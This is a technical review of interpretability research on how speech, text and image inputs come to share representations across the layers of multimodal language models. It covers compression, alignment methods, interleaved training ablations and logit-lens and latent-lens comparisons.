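The middle layer gives the best result. In Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning on Phi-4-Multimodal, rewarding similarity in layers 11 to 20 also helped more than rewarding it only in the first or last layers. However, all five scores are consistent with a test of 300 questions, which would give each a sampling error of about 2.5 points. The gain at the middle layer is probably real, but the three-point lead over the later layer amounts to nine questions and could be chance.

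In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the loss at the middle layer raised accuracy by almost a third when the speech sequence already had a rate close to that of text, so length alone did not produce all the benefit of text-like input. They do not report how similar speech and text states became at any layer, or whether the loss also changed the surrounding layers.

### Compressing spoken questions

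Hsu and colleagues shortened the speech given to Qwen2.5-Omni without retraining the model. They played the recordings 1.2 times as fast at the same pitch, cut out silences, or merged speech positions inside the model. The first two changes removed about 17% of the audio, while merging removed about 44% of the whole input sequence.

They ran the BBH questions under two protocols. The first allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens, and the model answered 178 questions correctly from text but incorrectly from speech. The second used identical instructions for speech and text and allowed 256 tokens, and the model made 233 such errors. The last three columns cover all 1,000 questions under the second protocol, including those the model got right from speech at first. In the last row, the model receives a Whisper transcript instead of the recording, for comparison.

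| Change | Repaired, of 178 | Repaired, of 233 | All repairs | New errors | Net change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster playback | 61 | 113 | 151 | 129 | +2.2 (−1.1 to 5.4) |
| Silence trimming | 68 | 104 | 139 | 126 | +1.3 (−1.9 to 4.5) |
| Token merging | 26 | 99 | 139 | 154 | −1.5 (−4.8 to 1.8) |
| Whisper transcript | not tested | 181 | 219 | 119 | +10.0 (6.7 to 13.4) |

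Compression corrected some wrong answers but introduced new errors, and no form of it clearly changed overall accuracy. Most of these questions have two possible answers, so anything that changes a wrong answer will usually correct it. Faster playback also corrected the answers to 38 of the 152 questions that the model had got wrong from both speech and text, but it made about a fifth of the answers that had been right wrong.

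The compressed recordings repaired a larger share of the errors specific to speech (42% to 48% in the second protocol) than of the errors common to both inputs (23% to 26%). This could mean that compression helps with speech in particular. But if the model can answer a question from text, it probably also comes close to answering it from speech, so any small disturbance might be enough to correct the answer. Slowing the recordings down by the same factor would be a good control, because if that repaired as many errors, shortening would not be the reason.

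The amount of compression does not predict the benefit either. Merging removed the most positions and repaired the fewest errors under both protocols, though it also changes the contents of the remaining states. An earlier version of the test merged similar positions only from layer 7 to an end point between layers 15 and 21. This changed accuracy by −0.2 to +0.5 points.

Questions answered incorrectly only in speech had slightly longer recordings, averaging 23.6 seconds, compared with 22.4 seconds for questions answered correctly in both speech and text. The speaking rate was almost the same, at 0.45 and 0.44 seconds per word respectively. The questions had more words, but the speech for each word was no more redundant.

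### Attention coverage and the revised explanation

In the first version of their study, from March 2026, Hsu and colleagues named redundancy as the root cause of the gap, concluding that "the core problem is that speech tokens are individually weak." Besides the repetition test, their main evidence was that 90% of the attention from the last position was spread over 101 tokens for speech but only 8 for text.

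Those counts came from the layer and attention head with the largest difference between speech and text, so they are an extreme case. Most of the difference also reflects input length. Coverage was 12.3% of all positions for speech and 8.3% for text.

The revised version, from October 2026, instead reports the typical ratios of speech to text coverage mentioned earlier, 2.20 in the middle layers and 3.74 in the late ones. If the model attended to the same words in speech and text, and equally to every position of each spoken word, the ratio would be about 7.5. The measured ratios are well below that, which suggests that the model attends mainly to some of each spoken word's positions, although text shared by both prompts also lowers the ratios. The recording's length is the same at every layer, so it cannot explain why the ratio rises in the late layers.

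The revision no longer attributes the gap to one cause. It describes repeated text as unlike anything in normal use, and it reports new errors as well as corrected ones. Its attention edit only slightly changed the model's preference between answers. Redundancy may still contribute to the gap, but these experiments do not show how much.

### One speech position per text token

Some developers remove the difference in length altogether. In the method called TASTE, which *TASLA* (2025) describes and extends, a speech recogniser first produces a transcript. Each text token then collects the relevant sound from the encoder through attention:

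$$z=\text{Attn}\left(E(v),\,h^{(L)},\,h^{(\ell)}\right).$$

The queries are the embeddings $E(v)$ of the text tokens, the keys come from the encoder's last layer $h^{(L)}$, and the values come from another encoder layer $h^{(\ell)}$. There is one query per token, so the speech sequence has as many vectors as the transcript has tokens.

TASTE needs an external recogniser and was not designed for live conversation. *TASTE-Streaming* (Tseng and Lee, 2026) builds a recogniser into the encoder and matches TASTE's performance with less delay. *StreamAlign* (2026) aligns shorter stretches of sound with pieces of words as the audio arrives.

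*TASTE2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to dialogue. Its model works with pairs, each made up of a text token and a continuous vector for its sound. The better of two versions scored 56.3% on Llama Questions, compared with 57.3% for the text model Qwen2.5-7B. The paper reports that it kept 98.2% of the text model's accuracy, while Moshi, which processes several parallel streams of speech tokens, kept 83.1%.

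That is weak evidence about convergence, because TASTE2 receives the words as text. So does TextPro-SLM, which Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) built from Qwen2.5 in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*. Its input is an ordinary transcript preceded by one vector that summarises how the speaker sounded. Cui and colleagues measure the gap against the original text model rather than within one model. At 7 billion parameters, the average gap over six benchmarks was 0.7 points, compared with 3.1 for Qwen2.5-Omni. On spoken maths problems, the gaps were 5.0 and 19.7 points.

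Cui and colleagues also gave the same recogniser's transcripts to the original Qwen2.5-7B. The average gap was 3.6 points, slightly larger than Qwen2.5-Omni's gap with full-length speech, so shorter input alone does not explain TextPro-SLM's advantage on these benchmarks. Much of that advantage comes from its further training on answers from the text model. The input format could matter more on the maths problems, but the paper does not report the same comparison there.

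Tan, Inaguma and colleagues (2025), in *SSR*, provide a better test because their language model receives no text tokens for the spoken words. An aligner cuts the recording into one segment per token of the transcript. A small transformer reads the encoder's output, and the connector keeps only the vector at the end of each segment. During training, this vector $z_i$ has to match the input embedding $h_i$ of its token in both direction and distance:

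$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[5\left(1-\cos(z_i,h_i)\right)+\|z_i-h_i\|^2\right].$$

The language model, Llama 3, stays frozen at this stage. With spoken questions and written answer options, it scored 64.2% on the team's own spoken version of MMLU. A version of Spirit LM that the team trained from Llama 3 scored 40.5%. The two systems differ in their encoders, training and form of speech input as well as in sequence length, so the 24-point gap is not due to length alone.

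A gap between speech and text remains even when both take up the same number of positions. On a test of choosing the right story ending, the frozen model scored 80.9% with all-text input and 69.3% with all-speech input. The aligner used the transcript to find the segments. With an aligner that uses only the recording, the speech score fell to 62.2%. Finding word boundaries is therefore part of the difficulty, and a lower frame rate does not solve it.

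Matching the input embeddings worked for Tan and colleagues, but Ye and colleagues found no benefit from alignment at the input. This is probably because Tan's method matches every token separately, while Ye's matches only the average over a sentence. An average of input embeddings does not preserve word order, and speech vectors could match it without any of them representing a particular word.

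SALMONN shows that a short speech sequence is not enough for good performance. Its adapter outputs about three vectors per second, close to the rate of text, but the model scored 25.3% on the same spoken MMLU questions. These have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Tan and colleagues attribute the result to the model's loss of abilities from its original text training.

### Layer profiles before and after shortening

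None of these studies compares speech states with text states layer by layer before and after changing the sequence length. Lee and colleagues measured similarity before and after the modules that shorten speech, but did not measure how the shortening affected later layers. Hsu and colleagues list layer measurements after compression as one of the tests still to do. Such measurements would be especially informative for speech vectors that match text embeddings at the input, as in Tan and colleagues' connector, because they would show whether the vectors stay close to text or become less similar to it in later layers.

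Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni both receive 25 speech positions per second, but only Qwen2.5-Omni has a band of high CKA in the middle layers, so the frame rate does not determine how CKA varies across layers.

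## Experiments that change the encoder, the starting weights or the training data

Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni differ in their text models and training data, and either difference could explain their different CKA profiles. Researchers cannot separate these effects by comparing finished models, but they can by training several versions of one model and changing one thing at a time. Three groups have done this with models that take discrete speech tokens.

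### Text pretraining and interleaved training

Sternberg and colleagues trained seven versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, all with the same architecture and number of training steps. Each version started from either the finished text model or random weights. Some versions were trained only on speech, and others on speech and text in separate sequences. In the rest, sequences that interleave speech and text supplied a third, two thirds or five sixths of the training tokens. The table gives the share of words in the fact prompts that the logit lens ranks in the top ten at any layer. The first row is the published SIMS model.

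| Starting weights | Training data | Current word | Next word | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text model (published SIMS) | One third interleaved | 61.9% | 23.9% | 41.6% |
| Text model | One third interleaved | 48.8% | 15.3% | 26.4% |
| Text model | Two thirds interleaved | 49.1% | 15.8% | 24.0% |
| Text model | Five sixths interleaved | 2.7% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Text model | Speech and text, separate | 3.8% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
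| Text model | Speech only | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random | Speech and text, separate | 5.8% | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Random | One third interleaved | 2.2% | 5.8% | 7.2% |

Interleaving raises recall of the current word from 3.8% to 48.8% when training starts from the text model, but lowers it from 5.8% to 2.2% when training starts from random weights. In these runs, the current word was readable only with both text pretraining and interleaved data. The scores are consistent with a test of 640 words, which is too large for sampling error to explain the 45-point difference.

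The few words recovered from the random-weight models may not be transcriptions. The one trained on interleaved data ranks the answer to a question in the top ten more often than the word being spoken, but a model can't work out the answer without identifying the words in the question. The lens probably favours some common tokens whatever the input. When Sternberg and colleagues counted only the top-ranked token, neither random-weight model recovered any words, while the pretrained model with one third interleaved data recovered 32.7%.

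Each version was trained on only about 1.3 billion tokens, which was too few for the 3-billion-parameter models with random starting weights to become competent text models. The experiment therefore shows that a good text model helps, but it doesn't show that the text model has to exist before speech training begins.

The published SIMS model also scores 13 points higher than the version that Sternberg and colleagues trained with nominally the same recipe, so differences of that size between the other versions may not be caused by the data. The results also depend on the decoder. The logit lens recovers fewer words from the model trained with two thirds interleaved data than from the published one, but the latent lens recovers more, both in the fact prompts (71.9% against 68.1%) and in natural speech (51.7% against 40.3%).

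The result for the model trained on five-sixths interleaved data is puzzling, because it had text pretraining and more interleaved data than any other model. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that too much interleaving may leave too little ordinary speech and text. But ordinary sequences still made up a sixth of its data, compared with a third in the version that recovered 49.1% of words. For their explanation to hold, halving that share would have to remove almost the whole effect.

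A failed training run could also produce such a sudden drop, and the study reports only one run for each mixture. However, Sternberg and colleagues write that all the models performed as expected on standard speech tests, where those trained without interleaving or text pretraining did worse than the rest. If the model with five sixths interleaved data understands speech normally, either the logit lens fails to detect its words or the model can work without representing them in a text-like form. A second training run and tests with the latent lens and linear probes would show which explanation is right.

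### Interleaving in Spirit LM

Spirit LM reports an earlier version of this test on Llama 2. It trained each model on 100 billion tokens, about 76 times as many as in the later test. Without interleaving, the rise in similarity between speech and text states disappeared. Two groups using different text models and measures have now found that mixing speech and text within a sentence matters.

Compared with training on separate speech and text, interleaving adds transcripts aligned with the recordings and makes the model continue a sentence across a switch between the two. Nguyen and colleagues trained another version that helps separate these effects. Its training data paired each written word with its spoken form, with the text first. Speech and text states became similar in this version too, but less so than with interleaving, particularly in the early and middle layers.

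This may be partly because the model can largely ignore the recordings when it predicts the next written word. To predict "cat" after the written word "the" and a recording of "the", it can use the written word alone. In an interleaved sentence, the preceding words may exist only as speech, so the model has to get their meaning from the recording. The comparison suggests that having to do this contributes to convergence, in addition to any effect of pairing speech with text.

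Spirit LM was also more accurate with interleaving on a test where the model chooses between a sensible ending to a story and an ending from a different story. With a spoken story and spoken endings, it scored 82.9% with interleaving and 74.0% without it. With a spoken story and written endings, it scored 88.6% with interleaving, compared with 71.9% for the version trained on word pairs. The published table lists the same 71.9% for the version without interleaving, and most of the two versions' other scores are also identical, which is probably a copying error.

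Random starting weights did much less harm in Spirit LM than in Sternberg's experiment. A version of Spirit LM trained from scratch scored 88.1% on spoken stories with written endings, almost the same as the version that started from Llama 2. With enough training, a model can therefore learn to connect speech with text without being pretrained on text first, at least well enough for an easy test. The version trained from scratch was much weaker on MMLU, where it scored 25.8%, close to chance, compared with 36.9% for the version that started from Llama 2.

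Nguyen and colleagues do not report how similar speech and text states became in the version trained from scratch. Measuring this at each layer would show whether convergence requires starting from a trained text model or just enough text in the training data. If the middle layers converged as they do in Spirit LM, Sternberg's low scores with random starting weights would probably be due to short training.

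### What the encoder has already done

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech to produce transcripts, so its encoder learned to supply the information a text decoder needs. *Whisper-AuT* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Omni's developers trained a similar encoder from scratch on 20 million hours of data, about 90% of it for speech recognition. That training may partly explain why words become readable inside Qwen3-Omni.

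HuBERT learns without transcripts. During training, it predicts discrete units for hidden parts of a recording from the sound on both sides. Like Whisper, it therefore uses later audio to interpret earlier sounds. The main difference between the two models is that Whisper learns from transcripts.

Even so, encoders like HuBERT learn a lot about words. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (Pasad, Chien and colleagues, 2023) studied ten encoders trained without transcripts, some of which also learned from images or video. It averaged the states for each spoken word and measured how strongly the averages correlated with the word's identity, pronunciation, part of speech and broad meaning.

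Correlations with pronunciation peaked in lower layers than correlations with part of speech or meaning. The peak layer for all three depended on what the encoder was trained to predict. In wav2vec 2.0, which predicts local features of the sound, the correlations peaked around the middle, at layers 5 to 7 of 12 in the smaller version. In HuBERT, which predicts units derived from one of its own intermediate layers, they peaked in much higher layers. Word information can therefore peak in an encoder's own middle layers even when no text is involved.

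To test how much word information the states contained, Pasad and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two recordings were of the same word. With states from layer 9 of HuBERT, the network's average precision was 0.94 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.84 for an earlier system that used spectrogram features. The states also contained some information about sentence meaning, because the similarity of averaged states matched human ratings of how close two sentences were in meaning considerably better than a count of their shared words did.

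In these encoders, information about a word's identity was strongest near the word's centre, whereas in Spirit LM, whose language model cannot use later sound, it was strongest near the end.

SIMS and Spirit LM receive much less information than the full HuBERT states contain. Each position carries one of about 500 units, and each unit has the same vector in every word. A unit carries at most about nine bits, so the language model must combine several positions to identify most words. The words that the logit lens finds in the middle layers of SIMS must therefore come largely from the language model's own computation. This is the best evidence that the encoder does not create the whole effect.

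The sequence of units still preserves most of the words. When Nguyen and colleagues converted Spirit LM's units back into sound and ran a speech recogniser on the result, the word error rate was 23.4%, compared with 16.2% for the original recordings. Much more of the speaking style was lost, and a classifier's accuracy at identifying it fell from 65.2% to 20.4%. Speech states in these models may look more like text partly because the units have removed much of what distinguishes speech from a transcript.

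It is harder to determine how much the encoder contributes in a Whisper-based model. In Whisper itself, Billa's character probe scores 0.26 at the first layer, 0.16 at layer 16 and 0.26 at the last layer. Despite the low final score, Whisper's decoder can write accurate transcripts from the encoder's output, and Chu and colleagues list a word error rate of 9.3% on English recordings from Common Voice. A low score on this probe therefore shows only that a linear classifier cannot identify the characters position by position, and the encoder's output can still contain the words.

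None of these experiments changes only the encoder while keeping the language model and training data fixed. A direct test would train the same text model twice on the same recordings, once with Whisper and once with HuBERT's continuous states, at the same frame rate. If speech and text states converged at the same depth in both models, Whisper's training on transcripts could not be the cause of the convergence.

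### Why Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox differ

Billa's character probe scores 0.50 at the first language-model layer of Qwen2-Audio and 0.03 at the same layer of Ultravox. However, CKA between speech and text is very low in most layers of Qwen2-Audio.

These results are compatible because the encoder can identify a word's sounds and characters, and even the word itself, without producing the vector that the text model would use. A language model receives written "France" as a single token, so its states don't need to spell out F, R, A, N, C and E in successive positions. Researchers could test for overlap by applying a word probe trained on Qwen2-Audio's speech states to its text states. Success would show that speech and text states store words in some of the same directions.

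Billa attributes Qwen2-Audio's high score to cross-attention, in which extra attention steps let the language model read the encoder's output separately, but Chu and colleagues describe no such component. Their training objective treats the weights of both the encoder and the language model as trainable, so further training to predict text may have made characters easier to read. This could also help explain why the probe does better on Qwen2-Audio than on Whisper's own last layer, although the halved frame rate may also contribute.

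Billa also uses cross-attention to explain why erasing characters damages Qwen2-Audio more than Ultravox, and why erasing pitch and energy makes Qwen2-Audio's characters harder to read. The measurements may still be valid, but the explanation does not fit, because Qwen2-Audio as Chu and colleagues built it has no cross-attention.

To test whether Qwen2-Audio behaves like a speech recogniser followed by its own text model, Billa combined Whisper with Qwen2-7B, but Chu and colleagues name the older Qwen-7B as the text model inside Qwen2-Audio. Agreement on sentiment fell from 0.62 to 0.54 when Billa replaced Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2-7B. Billa concludes that Qwen2-Audio processes sentiment differently from such a system, but some of the disagreement could also come from using the wrong text model.

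Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox differ in their text models, connecting modules and training, so comparing them cannot show which component determines when speech becomes text-like. Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and LLaMA-Omni all have encoders from the Whisper family, yet their CKA profiles differ sharply, so a Whisper encoder alone does not determine the profile.

### Extra layers around the text model

Cuervo, Moumen and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Speech Language Models with Improved Cross-Modal Transfer by Aligning Abstraction Levels*, changed how speech tokens connect to the text model. They argue that speech units describe sounds, while the first layers of a text model are trained to process pieces of words. If both enter at the same layer, the early layers have to assemble words from speech while also processing finished text tokens.

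Their SmolTolk models add two transformer layers that process speech before it enters the text model. Two more layers turn the result back into predictions of speech units. These output layers do not have to rely on the text model's last layer. A small module chooses how much weight $\omega_i^{(\ell)}$ to give each of its $L$ layers at each position:

$$\bar h_i=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\omega_i^{(\ell)}h_i^{(\ell)},\qquad \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\omega_i^{(\ell)}=1.$$

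A shortcut also passes the current speech embedding directly to the output layers, so the text model's later layers do not have to preserve every detail of the current sound and can hold more abstract information.

Cuervo and colleagues started from SmolLM text models and compared SmolTolk with baselines that only added speech units to the vocabulary. Both were trained on the same mixture of speech, text and interleaved sequences. The table gives accuracy for the medium-sized model (about 400 million parameters) on the easier story-ending test, where guessing would score 50%.

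| Version | Speech story, speech ending | Text story, speech ending | Speech story, text ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SmolTolk | 84.6% | 80.9% | 85.0% |
| Without choosing among layers | 82.6% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Without output layers | 80.7% | 76.1% | 84.1% |
| Without input layers | 82.3% | 70.1% | 75.0% |
| Without input or output layers | 77.6% | 58.8% | 63.7% |
| Baseline | 74.1% | 53.1% | 53.8% |

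The baseline has both text pretraining and interleaved data but scores close to chance when it has to connect speech with text, so the two are not always enough. They worked better in the 1.7-billion-parameter baseline, which reached 74.0% on spoken stories with written endings after 32 billion training tokens. The SmolTolk model of the same generation reached 87.1%.

The added layers increase the number of parameters by 11% to 15%, but the extra parameters do not explain the gain. With 16 billion training tokens, the smallest SmolTolk, at 150 million parameters, scored 81.0% on spoken stories with written endings. The baseline with more than ten times as many parameters scored 67.3%.

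Cuervo and colleagues also compared the states inside the medium-sized models. They found the 50 directions along which one kind of state varied most, then measured how much of the variation in the other kind lay along them. If the columns of $V$ are the 50 main text directions and the rows of $X$ are speech states with their mean removed, the score is

$$\frac{\|XV\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}.$$

The full model had the highest overlap between speech and text. Removing the input layers reduced the overlap in the early part of the text model, and removing the output layers reduced it in the later part. This is the clearest controlled evidence that changing how speech is connected to the text model changes the depth at which speech and text overlap. Two extra layers at the input can make some of the convergence happen earlier, so it is not limited to the middle layers.

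Like CKA, this score is unaffected by rotation, in this case within the 50 text directions, so overlap alone does not show that a spoken word has the same state as the written one. Cuervo and colleagues also did not change overlap by itself and measure accuracy, so the added layers could improve both overlap and accuracy without one causing the other.

The weights in SmolTolk's layer selector suggest why convergence may vary within a word. The last layer, which is best at predicting the next word, often receives more weight near word boundaries. Elsewhere, the model gives more weight to layers with information about the current sound. When Cuervo and colleagues treated peaks in the last layer's weight as word boundaries, the smallest model scored an F1 of 48.4% on TIMIT, against 24.5% for a dedicated method trained without word labels. However, SmolTolk's interleaved training gave it indirect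 information about boundaries.

*MOSS-Speech* (2025) found that speech and text states became more alike over roughly the first 25 transformer blocks, then diverged in the last four. The model therefore uses a related output design, with separate copies of those four blocks for text and speech. The late divergence fits the return to speech tokens near the output of SIMS.

### Forgetting and misalignment

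In the models that Xiang and colleagues trained, about a third of the drop in accuracy from text to speech came from the models getting worse at text. Billa discusses the study in which Cuervo and colleagues introduced the SALAD training method. They also compare an audio language model on speech with its original text model on the same words, and they attribute the drop to forgetting and to misalignment between speech and text. Misalignment can affect only the gap between the trained model's accuracy on text and on speech, and recognition errors may also contribute to that gap.

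In Spirit LM, the share of the loss that comes from forgetting depends on the task. On the harder story-ending test, Llama 2 scored 81.9% from text, while Spirit LM scored 79.4% from text and 64.6% from a spoken story with written endings. Forgetting accounts for 2.5 points of the 17.3-point loss, and the gap between text and speech within Spirit LM accounts for the other 14.8. On MMLU, further training lowered the text score from 46.2% to 36.9%, so forgetting matters much more for factual knowledge.

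In a controlled comparison between SmolTolk and its baseline, speech training caused almost no forgetting in either model. The largest SmolTolk scored 40.1% on MMLU after speech training, up from 40.0%, while its baseline fell by 0.8 points. Cuervo and colleagues attribute this retention to training on the same mixture of text as the original model, including mathematics and code.

On the harder story-ending test, SmolTolk and its baseline also had nearly identical text scores, at 73.6% and 73.5%. With spoken stories and written endings, SmolTolk scored 64.2% and the baseline 59.2%. The added layers therefore reduced the accuracy gap between all-text and spoken-story versions from 14.3 to 9.4 points by improving accuracy on spoken stories, with no loss on text.

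## The same measurements on image tokens and speech tokens

Comparing speech with images is informative only where researchers applied the same or nearly the same method to both. A vision-language model usually cuts a picture into small square patches, runs them through an image encoder and gives the language model roughly one vector per patch. These vectors, called image tokens, pass through the same layers as text.

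### The semantic hub hypothesis

According to Wu and colleagues, early layers map every kind of input into a shared space, middle layers compute in that space, and the last layers convert the result into the form of the output. They named this shared space the semantic hub, after a proposed region of the human brain that combines meaning from different senses.

The hypothesis makes two predictions. One is the relative test, in which an input must be closer to its match than to an unrelated input. The other is that the shared space is tied to the kind of data that dominates training, usually English text. For a Chinese sentence that begins "This paper is so hard to", a middle-layer state should favour the English word "write" over the Chinese word that actually comes next:

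$$p^{(\ell)}(\text{English word}\mid i)>p^{(\ell)}(\text{Chinese word}\mid i).$$

Both predictions held for Llama 3. Across 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, translations were more similar than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. On Chinese text, the logit lens favoured the English translation of the next word from about layer 17 until layer 31. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, the pattern reversed. BLOOM, a model with a more balanced mix of languages, had no dominant language in its middle layers, yet its states for translations were similar. Two kinds of input can therefore converge without becoming readable as English words, which is one more reason not to treat a failed logit lens reading of speech as evidence against convergence.

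SIMS models show a similar pattern, with speech in place of Chinese. The logit lens favours speech tokens in the early and late layers and text tokens in the middle layers. Unlike SIMS, many vision-language and audio language models have no output tokens for images or sounds, so Wu and colleagues used the relative test for these inputs.

The image experiments used 1,000 captioned photographs and two models, LLaVA, which attaches an image encoder to a text model, and Chameleon, which learned from images and text together. In both models, matching images and captions had more similar representations than mismatched ones. The logit lens results for individual image patches were less consistent. In LLaVA, the name of the object in a patch was much more probable than the name of a random object. In Chameleon, the correct name was more probable at only one middle layer, and the difference was not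 statistically significant.

Wu and colleagues also showed LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images. In the middle layers, the correct colour was the top-ranked word for up to about 20% of patches. The test covered 2,304 patches, or only four images at LLaVA's 576 patches each. The prompt asked about the colour before the image appeared, so the image positions could attend to the word "color". That could favour colour words in general, but it would not favour the correct colour over the others.

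The audio test used SALMONN and 1,000 ten-second clips with labels such as "duck quacking" and "playing cello". In the intermediate layers, clips were more similar to their own labels than to other labels, and the logit lens gave the words of the correct label a higher probability than those of a random one. This is weak evidence about speech and transcripts, because sounds such as quacking have no transcript. The test can detect shared meaning but not the conversion of spoken words into written ones. Wu and colleagues also averaged over all audio positions, because they saw no way to match SALMONN's positions to parts of a label. Mousavi and colleagues matched the positions to spoken words, but SALMONN's score on spoken question answering hardly depended on having the right transcript.

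The study's interventions may be its most useful part for speech. Wu and colleagues showed Chameleon two colours side by side, then replaced the states for one of them with the output vector of a new colour word minus that of the old one. At the best layer, the model correctly named both the new colour and the untouched one more than 80% of the time. They also played SALMONN an animal sound and asked whether the animal was a mammal. When they added the output vector of another animal's name minus that of the original at layer 13, the answer shifted towards the one for the new animal. This required the model to work out whether the new animal was a mammal, not just repeat an inserted word.

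These experiments resemble the proposed test of replacing the speech states for "France" with a text state for "Spain". They show that later layers can use word vectors placed at image or audio positions, but not that the original states had that form, particularly in Chameleon, where the edit discarded the original states.

### Logit lens readings of image patches

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) measured how often an image token's top-ranked word names the object in its patch. They used photographs with one large object and took the best layer for each image. Billa's precision score for speech is similar because it also counts top-ranked tokens position by position. The table shows both scores.

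| Model | Input | Positions with a matching word | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | Images | 23.7% | 25.7 of 33, on average |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | Images | 6.5% | 25.1 of 29, on average |
| Qwen2-Audio | Speech | 23% | 28 of layers 0 to 31 |
| Ultravox | Speech | 34% | 31 of layers 0 to 31 |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Billa accepts a word from anywhere in the transcript, whereas Neo and colleagues accept only the object's name and count "swe" (the start of "sweater") as a miss if the label is "person". Neo and colleagues also choose the best layer separately for each image, which raises their figures. The depths are easier to compare, and in all four models the best layer falls in the last quarter of the network. Neo and colleagues call this "middle-to-late", but it is later than the middle layers in which SIMS represents spoken words. The logit lens therefore provides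 no evidence that images become text-like earlier than speech does in models that output only text.

Individual tokens can give clear readings at much earlier layers than the one with the best average, as they do for speech in Qwen3-Omni. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), image patches showing a plate decode to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward.

Neo and colleagues also tested where LLaVA keeps the information about an object. When they replaced the tokens for the object and its immediate neighbours (33 on average) with an average image token, the model failed on 87% of the questions it had answered correctly. Replacing 40 random tokens had no effect. It is therefore reasonable to match an image patch to the object it shows, much as it is to match a speech state to the word being spoken.

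They then blocked attention from those object tokens to the last position, in about ten layers at a time. Blocking layers 15 to 24 reduced accuracy the most, to 82% of its original level, compared with 89% for layers 21 to 31. So LLaVA relies most on the object tokens in layers somewhat earlier than those where their words are easiest to read. The gap is larger in Qwen3-Omni, where the audio positions match the recording best in late layers, after they have stopped influencing the answer.

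### Latent lens readings from the input onward

Krojer and colleagues built nine vision-language models by pairing each of three text models with each of three image encoders. They froze both parts and trained only the module between them. With the latent lens, 60% to 85% of image tokens were interpretable at every layer, including the input, in almost all of the models. With the logit lens, fewer than 25% were interpretable in the early layers.

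When Sternberg and colleagues applied the latent lens to speech in SIMS, recall instead rose with depth and peaked in the later intermediate layers. Images therefore appear readable from the start and speech only later, though much of this contrast could come from differences between the two versions of the method.

Krojer and colleagues compare each image token with text states from eight different layers, while Sternberg and colleagues compare speech only with text states from the same layer. A same-layer search could miss matches, because image tokens at the input often resemble text states from much deeper in the network. In a model that combines OLMo with the SigLIP image encoder, most of the text states nearest to input tokens came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, most came from layer 16, whichever layer the image token was in. Krojer and colleagues call this pattern the "Mid-Layer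 Leap".

The scoring is also much looser for images. For speech, the exact word has to appear in the top ten. For images, a GPT-5 judge looks at the patch and its surroundings and counts a match if any of five words names something visible there, is conceptually related, or describes another part of the image. The judge agreed well with human raters (a kappa of 0.68). The 68% average for images is a raw rate, whereas Sternberg and colleagues report a frequency-matched baseline beside theirs.

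The remaining difference is in the models' inputs. A SIMS model receives discrete units that cannot carry much meaning, while an image model receives vectors from an encoder that has already combined information from the whole picture. Audio language models with a continuous encoder should be more like the image models. LLaMA-Omni appears to be, since on SpeechMMLU even its input vectors are most similar, as measured by CKA, to text states from the middle layers. Running Krojer's version of the latent lens on LLaMA-Omni would show whether its input vectors also resemble middle-layer text states for the right words.

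Other evidence also suggests that images align with text early. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) started from a text and adjusted images until their states matched the text's. According to Krojer and colleagues, recognisable content appeared from the first layer.

Krojer's nine models also allow a controlled comparison of encoders, which speech research lacks. Two of the encoders, CLIP and SigLIP, were trained on images with text. The third, DINOv2, was trained on images alone, much as HuBERT was trained on recordings without transcripts. DINOv2's tokens were about as interpretable as the others', although captions from the DINOv2 models scored 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the rest. So an image encoder's output can resemble text states inside the language model even if the encoder was not trained on text. If the same is true of speech, Whisper's training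 on transcripts may matter less for convergence than it seems to.

In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues added a correction for a few text states that were the nearest neighbours of most image tokens, whatever the image showed. These states had made three of the six existing models they tested, including Qwen2-VL, seem to lose interpretable tokens at some depths. After they standardised each coordinate separately for images and text, 50% to 80% of tokens were interpretable at all layers. The same standardisation could be another way to check whether a few dominant directions explain Qwen2-Audio's near-zero CKA in the middle layers.

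### Similarity and shared weights in frozen models

In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) compared images, video and audio in language models with frozen weights. Their audio came from AudioCaps, a set of captioned everyday sounds, so this study also provides little evidence about spoken words. They averaged the tokens of each example and measured cosine similarity, as Xiang and colleagues later did for speech.

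Each kind of input occupied its own narrow cone, with vectors all pointing in roughly the same direction. The average similarity to text was only about 0.1 in Vicuna and 0.15 in a version of LLaVA. The highest similarity between individual tokens rose through the middle layers and was greatest in the deep ones. This maximum also correlated with accuracy across training checkpoints, but that is weak evidence for the same reason as in Xiang's study of speech.

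Images and text were much more similar inside the layers than in the residual stream, with similarities of 0.45 and 0.58 right after the attention step. So the layers processed images and text more similarly than their residual-stream states would suggest. Qwen2.5-Omni's updates to speech and text are also partly similar. In both cases, it is unclear how much of the similarity depends on the content.

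Image, video and audio tokens also changed less than text tokens from layer to layer, and their vectors tended to be longer. This helps explain why many image tokens in Krojer's models keep matching the same text layer, as most speech layers do in Qwen2-Audio.

Shukor and Cord conclude that different inputs activate mostly the same weights. They ranked weights by their size and the activity reaching them, and kept the top 50% or 70% for each dataset. The overlap, measured as the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.69 for two sets of questions about images, 0.67 for images and sounds, and 0.65 for images and written captions. But two random selections would overlap by 0.33 if each kept 50% of the weights and by 0.54 if each kept 70%. Large weights also rank highly whatever the input, which raises the overlap.

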